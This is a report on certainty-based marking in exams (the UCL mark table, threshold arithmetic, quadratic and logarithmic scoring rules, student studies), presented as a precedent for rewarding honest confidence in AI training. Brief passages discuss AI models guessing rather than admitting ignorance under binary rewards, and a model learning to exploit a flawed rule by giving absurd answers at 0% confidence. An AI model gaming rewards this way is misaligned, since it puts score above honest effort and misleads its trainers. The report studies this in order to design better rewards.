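# Certainty-based marking in education as a precedent for rewarding honest confidence

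## How certainty-based marking works and where it came from

In certainty-based marking, students taking an exam state how sure they are of each answer. A confident answer earns more than a hesitant one if it is right and loses more if it is wrong. Teachers and psychologists have tried versions of the idea for about a century. This section focuses on the version that the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced at University College London (UCL) in 1994 under the name confidence-based marking.

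Suppose a true-false question reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia." A student correctly ticks "true" and then chooses one of three confidence levels. The answer earns 1 mark at level 1, 2 marks at level 2 and 3 marks at level 3. If the student had ticked "false", the marks would have been 0, -2 and -6.

| Confidence level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 |
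| 2 (middle) | 2 | -2 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | -6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

The levels have numbers or neutral labels because people interpret words such as "very sure" or "guess" differently, as Gardner-Medwin points out in *Confidence-Based Marking*, whereas a loss of 6 marks means the same to everyone.

### The basic terms

The uncertainty lies in the student's memory and reasoning, since Canberra either is the capital or it isn't. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, treats confidence as a forecast: a student who judges it to be 0.7 on many different questions, and judges well, will be right on about 70% of them. That figure is the probability of being right. The confidence report is what the student then tells the examiner, as a level or a percentage.

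The expected mark is the average an answer would earn, given the probability that it is right and the level chosen. With a 70% chance of being right, level 1 brings 0.7 marks on average. Level 2 brings 0.7 × 2 minus 0.3 × 2, which is 0.8. Level 3 brings 0.7 × 3 minus 0.3 × 6, which is only 0.3, because the rare large losses eat up most of the gains. The same sum for a coin-toss and for a near-certainty gives a very different picture:

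| Chance of being right | Expected mark at level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | -1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.8 | 2.55 |

A student's best choice moves up one level when the chance of being right passes about 67%, and again at 80%. This makes the UCL table a proper marking scheme, meaning that students get the highest expected mark by reporting their true confidence. With three levels, they do this by choosing the level whose range contains their own estimate. Some teachers ask for the estimate itself. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes courses at Stanford, Illinois and Texas in which students write a probability against every option of a multiple-choice question, and a formula called a proper scoring rule turns those probabilities into marks.

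Many exams already use negative marking, which deducts marks for wrong answers and gives zero for a blank, without asking about confidence. Frary, in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that candidates are usually told to leave a question blank if they would be guessing blindly among all the choices, and otherwise to guess. With four choices and a deduction of a third of a mark, a blind guess averages zero. But candidates can only answer or leave a blank, so they have to agonise over questions where they are partly sure. Level 2 in the UCL table is plain negative marking with equal gains and losses, much like the marking UCL's medical exams used when the scheme began. The new part was the levels on either side of it. Since a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, a student never does better by leaving a blank.

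Two qualities of a student's confidence reports affect the total mark, and a student can have one without the other. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (Leclercq, Jans and colleagues, 2000) gives the simplest case, in which a student who attaches 60% confidence to ten answers should get six of them right. In the first UCL trials, with anonymous volunteers revising physiology, Gardner-Medwin found that 56% of answers were right at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure is within the range where that level gives the highest expected mark.

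The other quality is discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Suppose two students each get 70 out of 100 true-false questions right. Anna can't tell which of her answers are shaky, so she marks everything at level 2, the best level for a 70% success rate, and her total is 80. Ben can tell his 50 solid answers from his 50 guesses. He marks the solid ones at level 3 and gets 45 right, and he marks the guesses at level 1 and gets 25 right, for a total of 130. Both students are well calibrated, but only Ben discriminates. If he were overconfident and marked his guesses at level 2, he would still be separating the two groups, but his total would fall to 105.

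### Misjudging confidence and misstating it

In Bickel's notation, *p* is the student's private estimate of the chance of being right, and *r* is the chance the student reports. A proper marking scheme discourages students from misstating their confidence by reporting an *r* different from *p*, but it does little about students who misjudge their chance of being right and so have the wrong *p*. A student who feels 95% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time will honestly pick level 3, expecting 2.55 marks an answer but averaging 0.3.

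The marking scheme gives students who want the highest average no reason to misstate their certainty. They can still misjudge *p*, but doing so loses them marks, and with feedback they may learn from the loss. *Using certainty-based marking*, the guide on the widely used course platform Moodle, tells students that they can't expect to gain by misrepresenting their certainty. It separately suggests that students who find too many errors among their confident answers look for carelessness, misconceptions or questions they only half understood.

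The two errors can look identical on the answer sheet. Too many wrong answers at level 3 could come from a student who believed every one of them or from one who was showing off. Pride can be a motive, since Gardner-Medwin has watched newcomers, especially staff, treat anything below level 3 as a blow to their ego. Low certainty can be ambiguous too. In *Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education*, Remesal, García-Mínguez and colleagues (2024) gave students at the University of Barcelona the same ten-question test three times in a term, using the UCL marks. By the third round, the 65 students without an earlier degree had drifted towards low certainty. They may have become less sure of themselves, or they may have been avoiding negative scores or aiming for a total between 1 and 10 because it looked like an ordinary grade. The researchers could not tell which, and the low certainty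 would be an honest report only if the students had really lost confidence.

### Why people who train AI models care

Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a program or another model gives it a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 on average, so the model gains by guessing instead of admitting ignorance, as a student does in an exam without penalties. This reward also gives the model no reason to sound less sure of a guess than of a fact. A confidence reward, which depends on both the correctness of the answer and the confidence report, would apply the UCL principle to the model. The analogy is imperfect because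 a student reads the mark table and decides what to tick, whereas a model may never see the reward formula and acquires its habits through repeated adjustment. Experiments on models are therefore needed to find out whether such a reward produces honest reports.

### From rules of thumb to proper schemes

Psychologists were asking people how confident they were in their answers well before anyone had a theory of how to mark those confidence ratings. *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence*, by Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff, traces the practice to 1911, when Henmon observed that confidence generally rises with accuracy but is not a reliable guide to it. Using confidence to weight marks goes back to Hevner's 1932 work on true-false tests, where it reportedly made the scores more reliable. Echternacht's 1971 review for the Educational Testing Service, *The Use of Confidence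 Testing in Objective Tests*, also begins its history with Hevner.

These weights did not ensure that an honest student would come out ahead. Probability theorists worked out how to ensure this in the 1960s. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probability as a person's degree of belief, published methods in 1965 for detecting partial knowledge of a test item. A year later, in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) stated the full requirement that, whatever a student's level of knowledge, the expected score should be highest if and only if the student reports their real degrees of belief. For questions with two possible answers, they derived the exact condition a scheme must meet and a way to generate practically unlimited schemes that meet it. They also covered questions where students supply their own answer. The US Air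 Force funded part of this work under a project on command and control, which shows that interest in the problem already extended beyond schools.

The American statistician Leonard Savage took the mathematics further in a paper on eliciting personal probabilities, published in December 1971, the month after his death. The first nine sections develop the mathematics of scoring rules, and the tenth covers practical matters. Sono (2006) writes in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the tenth section, that Savage's paper drew on at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti.

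Teachers were slow to adopt these schemes, and accounts of why differ. Leclercq and colleagues blame poor methods for the failure of confidence marking between 1960 and 1980. Researchers used vague verbal levels and gave students neither training nor feedback on their calibration. They also combined knowledge and self-assessment into one total without recognising that these were two separate measures. The most serious flaw for the purposes of this report is that they often set the marks by rule of thumb, so some scales rewarded students for misreporting their confidence, mostly without students or teachers noticing. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues point instead to the students. Studies around 1970 suggested that people differ in how certain they tend to feel, that their knowledge does not fully explain this tendency, and that it distorts weighted scores. Interest then shifted to using confidence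 questions to prompt reflection or find firmly held misconceptions.

Both accounts may well be right, but better design can fix a bad mark scale more easily than it can offset a stable trait in the people answering. Leclercq was also defending a method he had spent his career on, which is a reason for some caution about an explanation that blames only other people's experiments.

He spent that career at the University of Liège, where he had already surveyed the field at length in *Confidence marking, its use in testing* (1982). His "degrees of certainty" replace verbal levels with six percentages: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. He chose six because his experiments suggested that people can hardly distinguish more than about seven regions of the probability scale. By 2000 the Liège group had collected these certainty ratings from about 4,000 first-year students at eight Belgian universities, who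 each answered 45 vocabulary questions.

Darwin Hunt, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, developed tests based on self-assessment and wrote *Effects of Human Self-Assessment Responding on Learning* (1980) for the US Army's research institute. A version that Hassmén and Hunt published in 1994 has five confidence levels, with 20, 54, 74, 94 or 100 marks for a right answer and 10, -8, -32, -64 or -120 for a wrong one. Gardner-Medwin accepts that these marks favour honest reports in principle, but objects that nobody can remember them and that some people promoted the test for use without students knowing the marks.

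### UCL and after

The UCL scheme began as a study aid. Gardner-Medwin worried that strong students could get most answers right from superficial associations, and that weaker students imitated them by rote learning. Ordinary marking gave neither group much reason to check an answer against anything else they knew. Physiology departments in most of the London medical schools supported the first software, which students used for practice while their real exams took no account of confidence. From 2001 UCL used the same marks in parts of its medical exams, partly because students preferred them, and Gardner-Medwin reports that scores became more reliable as a result. By then the students had practised extensively online, which sets UCL apart from some earlier experiments.

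Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006) note in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* that certainty-based marking was initially called "confidence-based". They describe a range of uses, including compulsory maths tests at UCL that students could repeat indefinitely with fresh numbers. In clinical seminars at Imperial, the certainty levels corresponded to phrases such as "need to confirm", which are closer to the decisions a junior doctor makes. Students at more than 30 British universities were accessing the software from campus computers, but their teachers were much slower to adopt it, despite what the paper describes as a usually enthusiastic reception at conferences.

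Moodle has since made the scheme available to any institution that runs the platform, with the same mark table. Its guide limits the method to questions with a single answer, because one confidence report cannot cover several judgments. The Barcelona tests ran on Moodle. Remesal and colleagues credit the 3-to-minus-6 marks to Leclercq, but this is probably a mistake, because Leclercq's own levels are percentages and Gardner-Medwin's first article on the scheme does not cite him. Of the 1,407 students who began the Barcelona programme, 258 completed all three tests and a questionnaire. Their marks did not affect their course grades.

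## Setting the marks so that honest confidence pays best

The marks in the UCL table depend on each other, so changing one can remove any reason to choose a particular level. A teacher may want to reduce the 6-mark penalty for a wrong answer at level 3, because it looks harsh beside the 3-mark gain for a right one. If the teacher cut the penalty to 4 and kept the other marks the same, level 3 would be the best choice for any answer more than 67% likely to be right, level 1 would be best for anything less likely, and students would never have a reason to choose level 2.

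### Where 67% and 80% come from

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. Level 1 gives 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected mark is *p*. The expected mark is 2*p* - 2(1 - *p*) = 4*p* - 2 at Level 2 and 3*p* - 6(1 - *p*) = 9*p* - 6 at Level 3.

Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected mark when 4*p* - 2 = *p*, at *p* = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 do so when 9*p* - 6 = 4*p* - 2, at *p* = 4/5. These are the 67% and 80% thresholds that students learn. Small misjudgements near a threshold lose a student few marks on average. At 75%, for example, the expected mark is 1 at level 2 and 0.75 at levels 1 and 3.

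Treating each step up in confidence as a side bet on the student's own answer gives the same thresholds more quickly and makes other schemes much easier to judge. Level 1 is the baseline every student gets for answering. Moving up to level 2 adds one mark if the answer is right and takes away two if it is wrong. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds another mark if the answer is right and takes away another four if it is wrong, since the penalty goes from 2 to 6. The first bet breaks even for a student who is right twice for every time they are wrong, and the second for a student who is right four times for every time they are wrong. Gardner-Medwin also gave the thresholds as odds of 2:1 and 4:1 when he first described the scheme.

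If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a bet that adds 1 mark for a right answer and takes away *L* marks for a wrong one is worth *p* - *L*(1 - *p*) marks on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Examiners usually start with a threshold and work out the penalty. For the bet to gain marks on average only when *p* is above some threshold *t*, the penalty has to be *t*/(1 - *t*). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, 90% needs 9 and 99% needs 99.

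*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes the same formula for tests of AI language models. Each question would state a threshold, *t*, for how confident the model must be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses *t*/(1 - *t*). The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which must be a slip, because the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a test-taker who is 70% sure would gain 0.1 marks on average by ignoring the instruction and answering.

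Other researchers write the rule differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 - *t* for a right answer and deducts *t* for a wrong one, so the expected mark is *p* - *t*. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tests models with marks that are never negative: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, starts with a penalty of 4 and derives a threshold of 80%, the same bet as UCL's last step. These are all the same rule, because multiplying every mark by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every mark including the one for a blank, does not change the best choice.

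When there are several certainty levels, the threshold for each step up must be higher than the one before. A student cannot take the second side bet without also taking the first, so if a later bet is more attractive than an earlier one, students who want it will accept the earlier one to get it and skip the level in between.

### Other sets of marks

The UCL marks suit true-false questions, where nobody's chance of being right should fall below 50%, because a student who thinks "true" is only 40% likely should tick "false". Level 1 then covers answers with a 50% to 67% chance of being right, level 2 covers 67% to 80%, and level 3 covers anything higher. But when a question has five options or asks for a number, a student's best answer may have only a 30% chance of being right, so level 1 has to cover everything from zero to 67%.

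Gardner-Medwin therefore tried softer penalties of 0, -1 and -4 for such questions, with the same 1, 2 and 3 for right answers. The expected marks are *p*, 3*p* - 1 and 7*p* - 4. Moving from level 1 to level 2 risks one mark to gain one, and moving from level 2 to level 3 risks three to gain one, so the thresholds fall at 50% and 75%, which divides the full range more evenly. The same marks would suit true-false questions poorly, because confidence there starts at 50% and level 1 would never have a higher expected mark than level 2.

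The even spacing mattered less than he had expected. He looked at more than 10,000 answers from people practising for a biomedical admissions test under the softer penalties, most of them new to the method. Their choices fitted the thresholds of the original UCL table better than those of the table they were using. Beginners seem to bring their own sense of what a middling level means, and a small change in the penalties does not immediately change it. A second table also gives students one more thing to remember. Moodle has kept the original marks for every type of question.

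#### Marks that punish honesty

Gardner-Medwin's example of a bad scheme has marks of 1, 2 and 3 for right answers and -1, -2 and -3 for wrong ones. The only sensible choices are level 3 or a blank, although the scheme looks fair and is easier to remember than the UCL table. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected marks are 2*p* - 1, 4*p* - 2 and 6*p* - 3, so levels 2 and 3 are just level 1 doubled and tripled. A student with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 marks at the three levels. At 40% all three are negative and a blank is better. Every side bet is one mark against one, so a student who should take any of them should take them all. The scheme therefore penalises students who follow the teacher's advice and pick a low level when they are unsure.

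He attributed this scheme to Davies (2002), in *There's no Confidence in Multiple-Choice Testing*. Davies had planned to use it, but didn't after discussing the marks with his computing class at the University of Glamorgan. The students thought that people who knew the answer deserved more, and that nobody should lose marks after admitting they were unsure. The class ended up with three levels: "very confident" earned 4 marks for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one, "fairly confident" earned 2 or lost 1, and "not confident" earned 1 or lost nothing.

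These marks are also faulty, though less obviously. Moving from "not" to "fairly" confident risks one mark to gain one, so it is worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right. Moving from "fairly" to "very" risks one mark to gain two, so its threshold is only 33%, when it should be higher than the first. A student who is 45% sure would reject the first step on its own, but the two steps together risk two marks to gain three, which is worthwhile above 40%. So "not confident" is best below 40%, "very confident" is best above it, and "fairly confident" is never best.

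The students did not use that strategy, and Davies's figures allow a rough estimate of the marks they lost by being honest. They took a 60-question test in which they chose a confidence level before seeing the answer options.

| Stated confidence | Share of questions | Share right | Average mark earned | Average mark had they chosen "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 71% | 84% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
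| Fairly | 22% | 58% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Not | 7% | 47% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The class averaged 58.6% of the maximum. If the students had clicked "very confident" on every question and then given the same answers, they would have averaged 63.3%. Davies noticed that some students did not realise they were giving up marks whenever they chose a lower level. One was pleased to have lost no marks on a wrong answer after choosing "not confident".

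He also tried four other sets of marks on the same answers, including the one he had first planned. One of his main concerns was that his students should not score worse than the previous year's, who had taken the test without confidence levels, and he judged the marks largely by the averages they produced. The middle level never beats both of the others in any of the five sets. A conscientious teacher can easily miss this, because the class average and the students' sense of fairness, though reasonable concerns, do not show when a level has become useless.

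#### Five levels

The five-level scheme of Hassmén and Hunt, with its top penalty of 120 marks, looks far stranger. It passes, though. Each threshold is the extra loss divided by the extra gain and extra loss together:

| Step | Extra gain if right | Extra loss if wrong | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 34 (from 20 to 54) | 18 (from 10 to -8) | 35% |
| Level 2 to 3 | 20 (from 54 to 74) | 24 (from -8 to -32) | 55% |
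| Level 3 to 4 | 20 (from 74 to 94) | 32 (from -32 to -64) | 62% |
| Level 4 to 5 | 6 (from 94 to 100) | 56 (from -64 to -120) | 90% |

The thresholds rise with each level, so every level is the best choice over some range of confidence, but the ranges are very uneven. Level 3 is best only for students who are 55% to 62% sure, and even in the middle of that range it beats its neighbours by only about 1.5 marks on a scale that goes up to 100. Level 4 covers everything from 62% to 90%. On true-false questions, level 1 is useless and level 2 is best only from 50% to 55%, so little more than three of the five levels are useful.

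### How many levels?

More levels give the examiner finer information. Under the UCL table, a student who is 82% sure and one who is 99% sure both choose level 3, so the examiner cannot tell them apart. But each extra level at the confident end requires a much larger penalty for errors. Suppose an examiner adds a level 4 for answers above 90%, worth one more mark if right. Under the penalty formula, an error must then lose nine more marks, so level 4 would earn 4 marks for a right answer and lose 15 for a wrong one. A further level at 95% would earn 5 and lose 34. The examiner can make these changes smaller, for example by offering an extra half mark for a right answer and taking off an extra four and a half for a wrong one, but students then have little reason to use the new level.

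In the limit, a student could simply state a percentage. *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025) describes such a scheme, built for a statistics course at Örebro University in Sweden. A right answer earns the stated confidence, so 70% earns 0.70 marks. Karlsson and Lunander derive the penalties with calculus, but the side bets give the same result. Each extra percentage point of confidence adds 0.01 marks if the answer is right. To break even at a confidence of *x*, it must take away about 0.01 × *x*/(1 - *x*) marks if the answer is wrong. Adding up these losses gives a mark for a wrong answer of *x* + ln(1 - *x*) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm. Karlsson and Lunander set the constant so that a blind guess, honestly reported, averages zero.

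On a question with four options, the penalty is 0.24 marks at 50% confidence, 0.68 at 75%, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%. At 100% the formula gives an infinite loss, which Karlsson and Lunander replaced with a loss of 5, the smallest whole number that deters a student who is 99% sure from claiming to be certain.

The researchers tried it on 126 students, who answered 20 questions by hand with a printed list of the penalties. They estimated that the typical student lost only about one mark out of a possible 20 through misjudged confidence. One student, though, scored -41. If the UCL marks were rescaled so that the top mark was also 1, the lowest possible total on 20 questions would be -40.

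#### Quadratic and logarithmic rules

Most other schemes that ask for a full probability use one of two proper scoring rules. Moon mentions the mathematical result that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of one-threshold scores, which connects these rules to the thresholds above. Reporting a probability is in effect deciding on many small bets, each with its own threshold. A student who reports 73% accepts every bet with a threshold below 73% and declines the rest. The rules differ in the size of the bet at each threshold.

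The quadratic rule, which forecasters know in a slightly different form as the Brier score, takes off marks in proportion to the square of the error. If a student reports confidence *r* in an answer and is right, the error is 1 - *r*; if the answer is wrong, the error is *r*. The logarithmic rule bases the mark on the logarithm of the probability the student gave to the correct answer. On a true-false question, a student who is 90% sure of a wrong answer has given the correct answer a probability of 10%.

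For true-false questions, the table below puts the quadratic and logarithmic rules on a scale similar to the UCL table's. Under both rules, a report of 50% earns zero and a right answer at 100% earns 3. The quadratic mark is then 3 - 12(1 - *r*)² if right and 3 - 12*r*² if wrong. The logarithmic mark is 3 + 3 log₂ *r* if right and 3 + 3 log₂(1 - *r*) if wrong. Each cell gives the mark for a right answer and then for a wrong one.

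| Confidence | UCL, best level | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 70% | 2 / -2 | 1.9 / -2.9 | 1.5 / -2.2 |
| 90% | 3 / -6 | 2.9 / -6.7 | 2.5 / -7.0 |
| 99% | 3 / -6 | 3.0 / -8.8 | 3.0 / -16.9 |
| 99.9% | 3 / -6 | 3.0 / -9.0 | 3.0 / -26.9 |
| 100% | 3 / -6 | 3 / -9 | 3 / no limit |

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ little up to about 90% confidence. Beyond that, the quadratic penalty levels off at 9 while the logarithmic one keeps growing. Under the quadratic rule, a student who reports 99% on answers that are right 90% of the time scores about 0.1 marks less per answer than if they had reported 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, they score about 0.6 less. Under the UCL table they lose nothing, because beliefs of 90% and 99% both lead to level 3.

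Whether the extra severity is good depends on what the marks are for. The logarithmic rule is better supported by theory. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that if the questions are independent, a forecaster's total logarithmic mark measures the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes. When students spread probabilities over three or more options, the logarithmic rule is also the only strictly proper rule, apart from rescaling, that depends only on the probability they gave to the correct option. Under the quadratic rule, two students who both gave the correct option 40% can get different marks because they spread the other 60% differently. Gardner-Medwin chose the UCL marks partly because, on true-false questions, they follow the logarithmic rule about as closely as three levels can.

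Greenberg was building an online program in which people practise making predictions and see their points after each one, and he found that the standard quadratic and logarithmic rules confused them. On a true-false question, the quadratic rule gives positive points to anyone who put at least 29% on the correct option, so people can earn points for a wrong answer. The logarithmic rule never gives a score above zero, even for a perfect answer. Greenberg also worried that a single huge loss would leave beginners unable to recover, or make them afraid of high confidence afterwards. That last point is his guess, though a plausible one.

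His remedy is to subtract the score that a pure guess would have earned, using one figure for right answers and another for wrong ones. The rule stays proper because neither figure depends on what the person reports. Admitting total ignorance then earns zero, right answers never lose points and wrong answers never gain them. He also sets a ceiling on the confidence that people can state, which makes the logarithmic rule's largest penalty finite, though still large. With a ceiling of 99% and a top score of 10, the worst error on a true-false question loses about 57 points.

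For an ordinary exam, the case for using only a few confidence levels seems strong. Students can remember six marks without having to look up a penalty or work with logarithms under time pressure. The Örebro students had to choose among 76 percentages, each with its own penalty. Asking for a full probability makes more sense when software does the arithmetic and the examiner needs to distinguish 85% from 99%. In that case, the quadratic rule is the safer default. The logarithmic rule suits work in which a near-certain error is far worse than a confident one.

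Greenberg wanted a small change in stated confidence to produce only a small change in points, which a scheme with only a few levels does not always do. Under the UCL table, when a student's confidence rises from 79% to 81%, the best choice moves from level 2 to level 3, and the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 2 marks to 6. The average mark hardly changes, since the two levels are worth the same at 80%, but students who dread losses may avoid level 3 until they are well past 80%.

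### Numbers or words

The thresholds work only if students choose levels by the marks attached to them. Verbal labels make this harder because the words already have meanings. Davies's students were given the marks and still chose "fairly confident" for answers that were right 58% of the time. The label described those answers well, but it was the wrong choice under those marks. If the levels had been called 1, 2 and 3, the students would have had less to guide them besides the marks.

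Asking students for percentages instead would not necessarily work better. Gardner-Medwin found that students rarely explain their choice of certainty level as a probability, even after being taught the theory, yet most use the levels in a nearly optimal way. He links this to research suggesting that people reason badly about abstract probabilities but rather well about visible risks and outcomes, which would include a 6-mark loss.

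In practice, designers have mixed words and numbers. An older version of Moodle's guide asked students whether they were "not very", "fairly" or "very" sure, with the percentage cut-offs in brackets after each. The current guide uses numbers, though a row in its table still describes the levels as "Unsure", "Mid" and "Quite sure". This is probably harmless as long as the marks or cut-offs appear next to the words. Phrases that describe an action, like Imperial's "need to confirm", leave less room for personal interpretation. But such a phrase has its own threshold in clinical practice, and the examiner should set the marks to match it. If a doctor ought to confirm anything less than 95% certain, a cut-off at 80% teaches students to skip confirmation when they are only 85% sure.

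### Checking a scheme before using it

Gardner-Medwin advises anyone designing a scheme to plot the expected marks, which takes only a few minutes. The horizontal axis shows the chance of being right, from 0% to 100%. Each confidence level is a straight line from the score for a wrong answer at the left edge to the score for a right answer at the right edge. The line for UCL's level 3 runs from -6 to 3. A blank answer is a flat line, usually at zero.

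The next step is to check which line is highest at each point. Each level should be highest over some range, and those ranges should follow the order of the levels. In the faulty 1, 2, 3 scheme, all three lines cross at 50%, and level 3 is highest from there on. In Davies's final scheme, the "fairly confident" line is never the highest. The check should leave out the part of the graph below the chance of a correct blind guess, since a level that is best only between 0% and 50% is no use on a true-false test. A level that is highest for only a few percentage points, like Hassmén and Hunt's level 3, passes this check but may not be worth including.

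An arithmetic alternative is to divide the extra loss at each step by the sum of the extra gain and extra loss, then check that the results rise from one step to the next.

The last check is whether a scheme rewards deliberate mistakes, which it can do even if it rewards honest confidence perfectly. Suppose a teacher lets students report any confidence *r* from 0% to 100%, and uses a quadratic rule that gives 1 - (1 - *r*)² marks for a right answer and 1 - *r*² for a wrong one. The rule is proper because honest reports earn the highest average mark. A student who is 50% sure of an answer and reports 50% gets 0.75 marks whether it is right or wrong. But if the same student picks an obviously absurd option and honestly reports 0%, they get a full mark, which is more than anyone who tried but was unsure. Few students would think of this in an exam, but an AI model could gradually learn to do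 it during training.

The scheme must meet the best-effort condition, which requires that a better chance of being right always raises the expected mark of a student who reports honestly. With a few confidence levels, this is easy to check on the graph, because every line should slope upwards, meaning that a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same level. The UCL lines rise by 1, 4 and 9 marks from left to right. With a full probability report, one can plot an honest student's expected mark at each value of *p* and check that the curve never falls. For the teacher's quadratic rule, the curve is 1 - *p*(1 - *p*), which falls from 1 at *p* = 0 to 0.75 at *p* = 0.5, then rises back to 1. Adding one extra mark for every right answer changes the curve to 1 + *p*², which rises all the way.

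## Preparing students and checking that they report honestly

A proper marking scheme rewards honest reporting, but only for students who know how each certainty level is marked and have some sense of the difference between being 70% and 90% sure. UCL students became familiar with both through online practice before the scheme was used in their exams. Teachers can then look for signs of honest reporting in the share of correct answers at each certainty level, although these figures are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem.

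### From explanation to exam

The explanation can be brief, since students need only the six marks, the two thresholds and the advice never to leave an answer blank. Moodle fits nearly all of this into one small table. Gardner-Medwin found that learners understand the logic much more readily by using the method than by hearing it explained, so a teacher can start a practice quiz within a few minutes.

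During practice, students get feedback after each answer. A student who picks level 3 because of a misconception loses 6 marks while they still remember why they felt sure. One UCL student told evaluators that this could be "quite a shock". Gardner-Medwin noticed that when students work in groups, one forceful person often decides the confidence level until the others find that they earn more by thinking a little. In his experience, brash students soon stop being brash after a few negative marks, and diffident students come to regret the marks they have missed.

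At the end of each exercise, the software shows students what share of their answers was right at each level. Suppose the figures are 60% at level 1, 85% at level 2 and 96% at level 3. The level 2 answers earned 1.4 marks each on average but would have earned 1.65 at level 3, so this student should be bolder. The percentages are reliable only when they are based on many answers. A student whose level 3 answers each have an 80% chance of being right will still get 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in five, and a teacher who then urged caution would be reacting to bad luck.

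Practice should use the same kinds of question as the exam. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin report that students who mostly practised on true-false questions tended to be overconfident on questions with longer lists of options. They may have needed more practice with the longer lists. Or a student may rule out three of five options for good reasons, then feel just as confident when choosing between the other two, even though that choice may be no better than chance. A teacher can briefly warn students about this mistake.

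Students also need time to judge how certain they are. In *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, a study at Tehran University of Medical Sciences, Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie allowed 15 extra seconds per question. They explained the marks at the start of the semester and again before each exam.

This preparation may improve the confidence reports without improving exam scores. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment*, report that using the method in one Dutch practice test made students like the course more but did not raise their exam scores. At the University of Melbourne, Buskes (2016), in *Effects of the introduction of an online practice exam utilising Confidence Based Marking*, compared final exam results with those of the two previous years. The average multiple-choice score was 28.2 out of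 40, against 28.0 in both earlier years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Practice and exams at UCL

The most detailed comparison of practice with real exams is Gardner-Medwin and Gahan's *Formative and summative confidence-based assessment* (2003). They analysed true-false answers from 331 UCL students, 190 women and 141 men. On average, each student had answered 1,005 questions in voluntary practice during the year and 500 in the end-of-year exams, all under the UCL mark scheme. For each certainty level, they calculated the share of answers that were right in practice and in exams.

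At each certainty level, most students' percentage of correct answers fell within the range where that level earns the best marks on average. Students used level 3 more cautiously in exams than in practice, so more of their level 3 answers were right. The difference in percentage correct between practice and exams was statistically significant at every level (p < 0.0001). Women and men did not differ significantly at any level, in practice or in exams.

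Attitudes to risk are an obvious explanation for the extra caution, but revision may account for some of the gap. Level 3 covers confidence from 80% to 100%. Students who know the material better by the end of the year will get more of their level 3 answers right, even if their threshold for choosing level 3 hasn't changed.

Averages for 331 people say little about any one of them. Gardner-Medwin also counted the students whose exam reports were significantly out of line. Only 2 were overconfident (1%), while 41 were underconfident (14%). He gave an example of each:

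| | Right at level 1 | Right at level 2 | Right at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range where the level pays best | below 67% | 67% to 80% | above 80% |
| An overconfident student | 50% | 59% | 73% |
| An underconfident student | 83% | 89% | 99% |

The overconfident student averaged 0.57 marks per answer at level 3, but would have averaged 0.92 by choosing level 2 for the same answers. The underconfident student averaged 0.83 marks per answer at level 1, but would have averaged 1.47 by choosing level 3 for those answers.

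The same imbalance appeared on a larger scale. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covered 17 exams, each with 250 to 300 true-false questions and more than 300 students. Gardner-Medwin re-marked the papers as if students had given each group of answers the certainty level that suited the proportion they got right. This raised the score by more than 2% on 18% of papers because the students had been underconfident, and on 3.1% because they had been overconfident. He describes most students as being within the right ranges, which is fair, but nearly one in five is enough to matter to an examiner.

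These results come from one university, and the students were about as well prepared as any class is likely to be. Gardner-Medwin designed the scheme and Gahan wrote some of its software, so both had an interest in its success. Gardner-Medwin acknowledges that groups might differ when they first use the method. The data show what practised students can do with true-false questions, but they provide little evidence about a class that first uses the scheme in an exam.

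### Evidence from elsewhere

Buskes used the UCL marks independently, with 751 first-year engineering students. The students could practise on optional quizzes all semester before taking a 40-question practice exam worth 5% of the course grade. Men got 47% of their answers right at level 1, 72% at level 2 and 91% at level 3, and women got 44%, 70% and 90%. The shares at levels 2 and 3 are within the UCL ranges. The level 1 shares are below the 50% expected from guessing on true-false questions, but these questions had five options.

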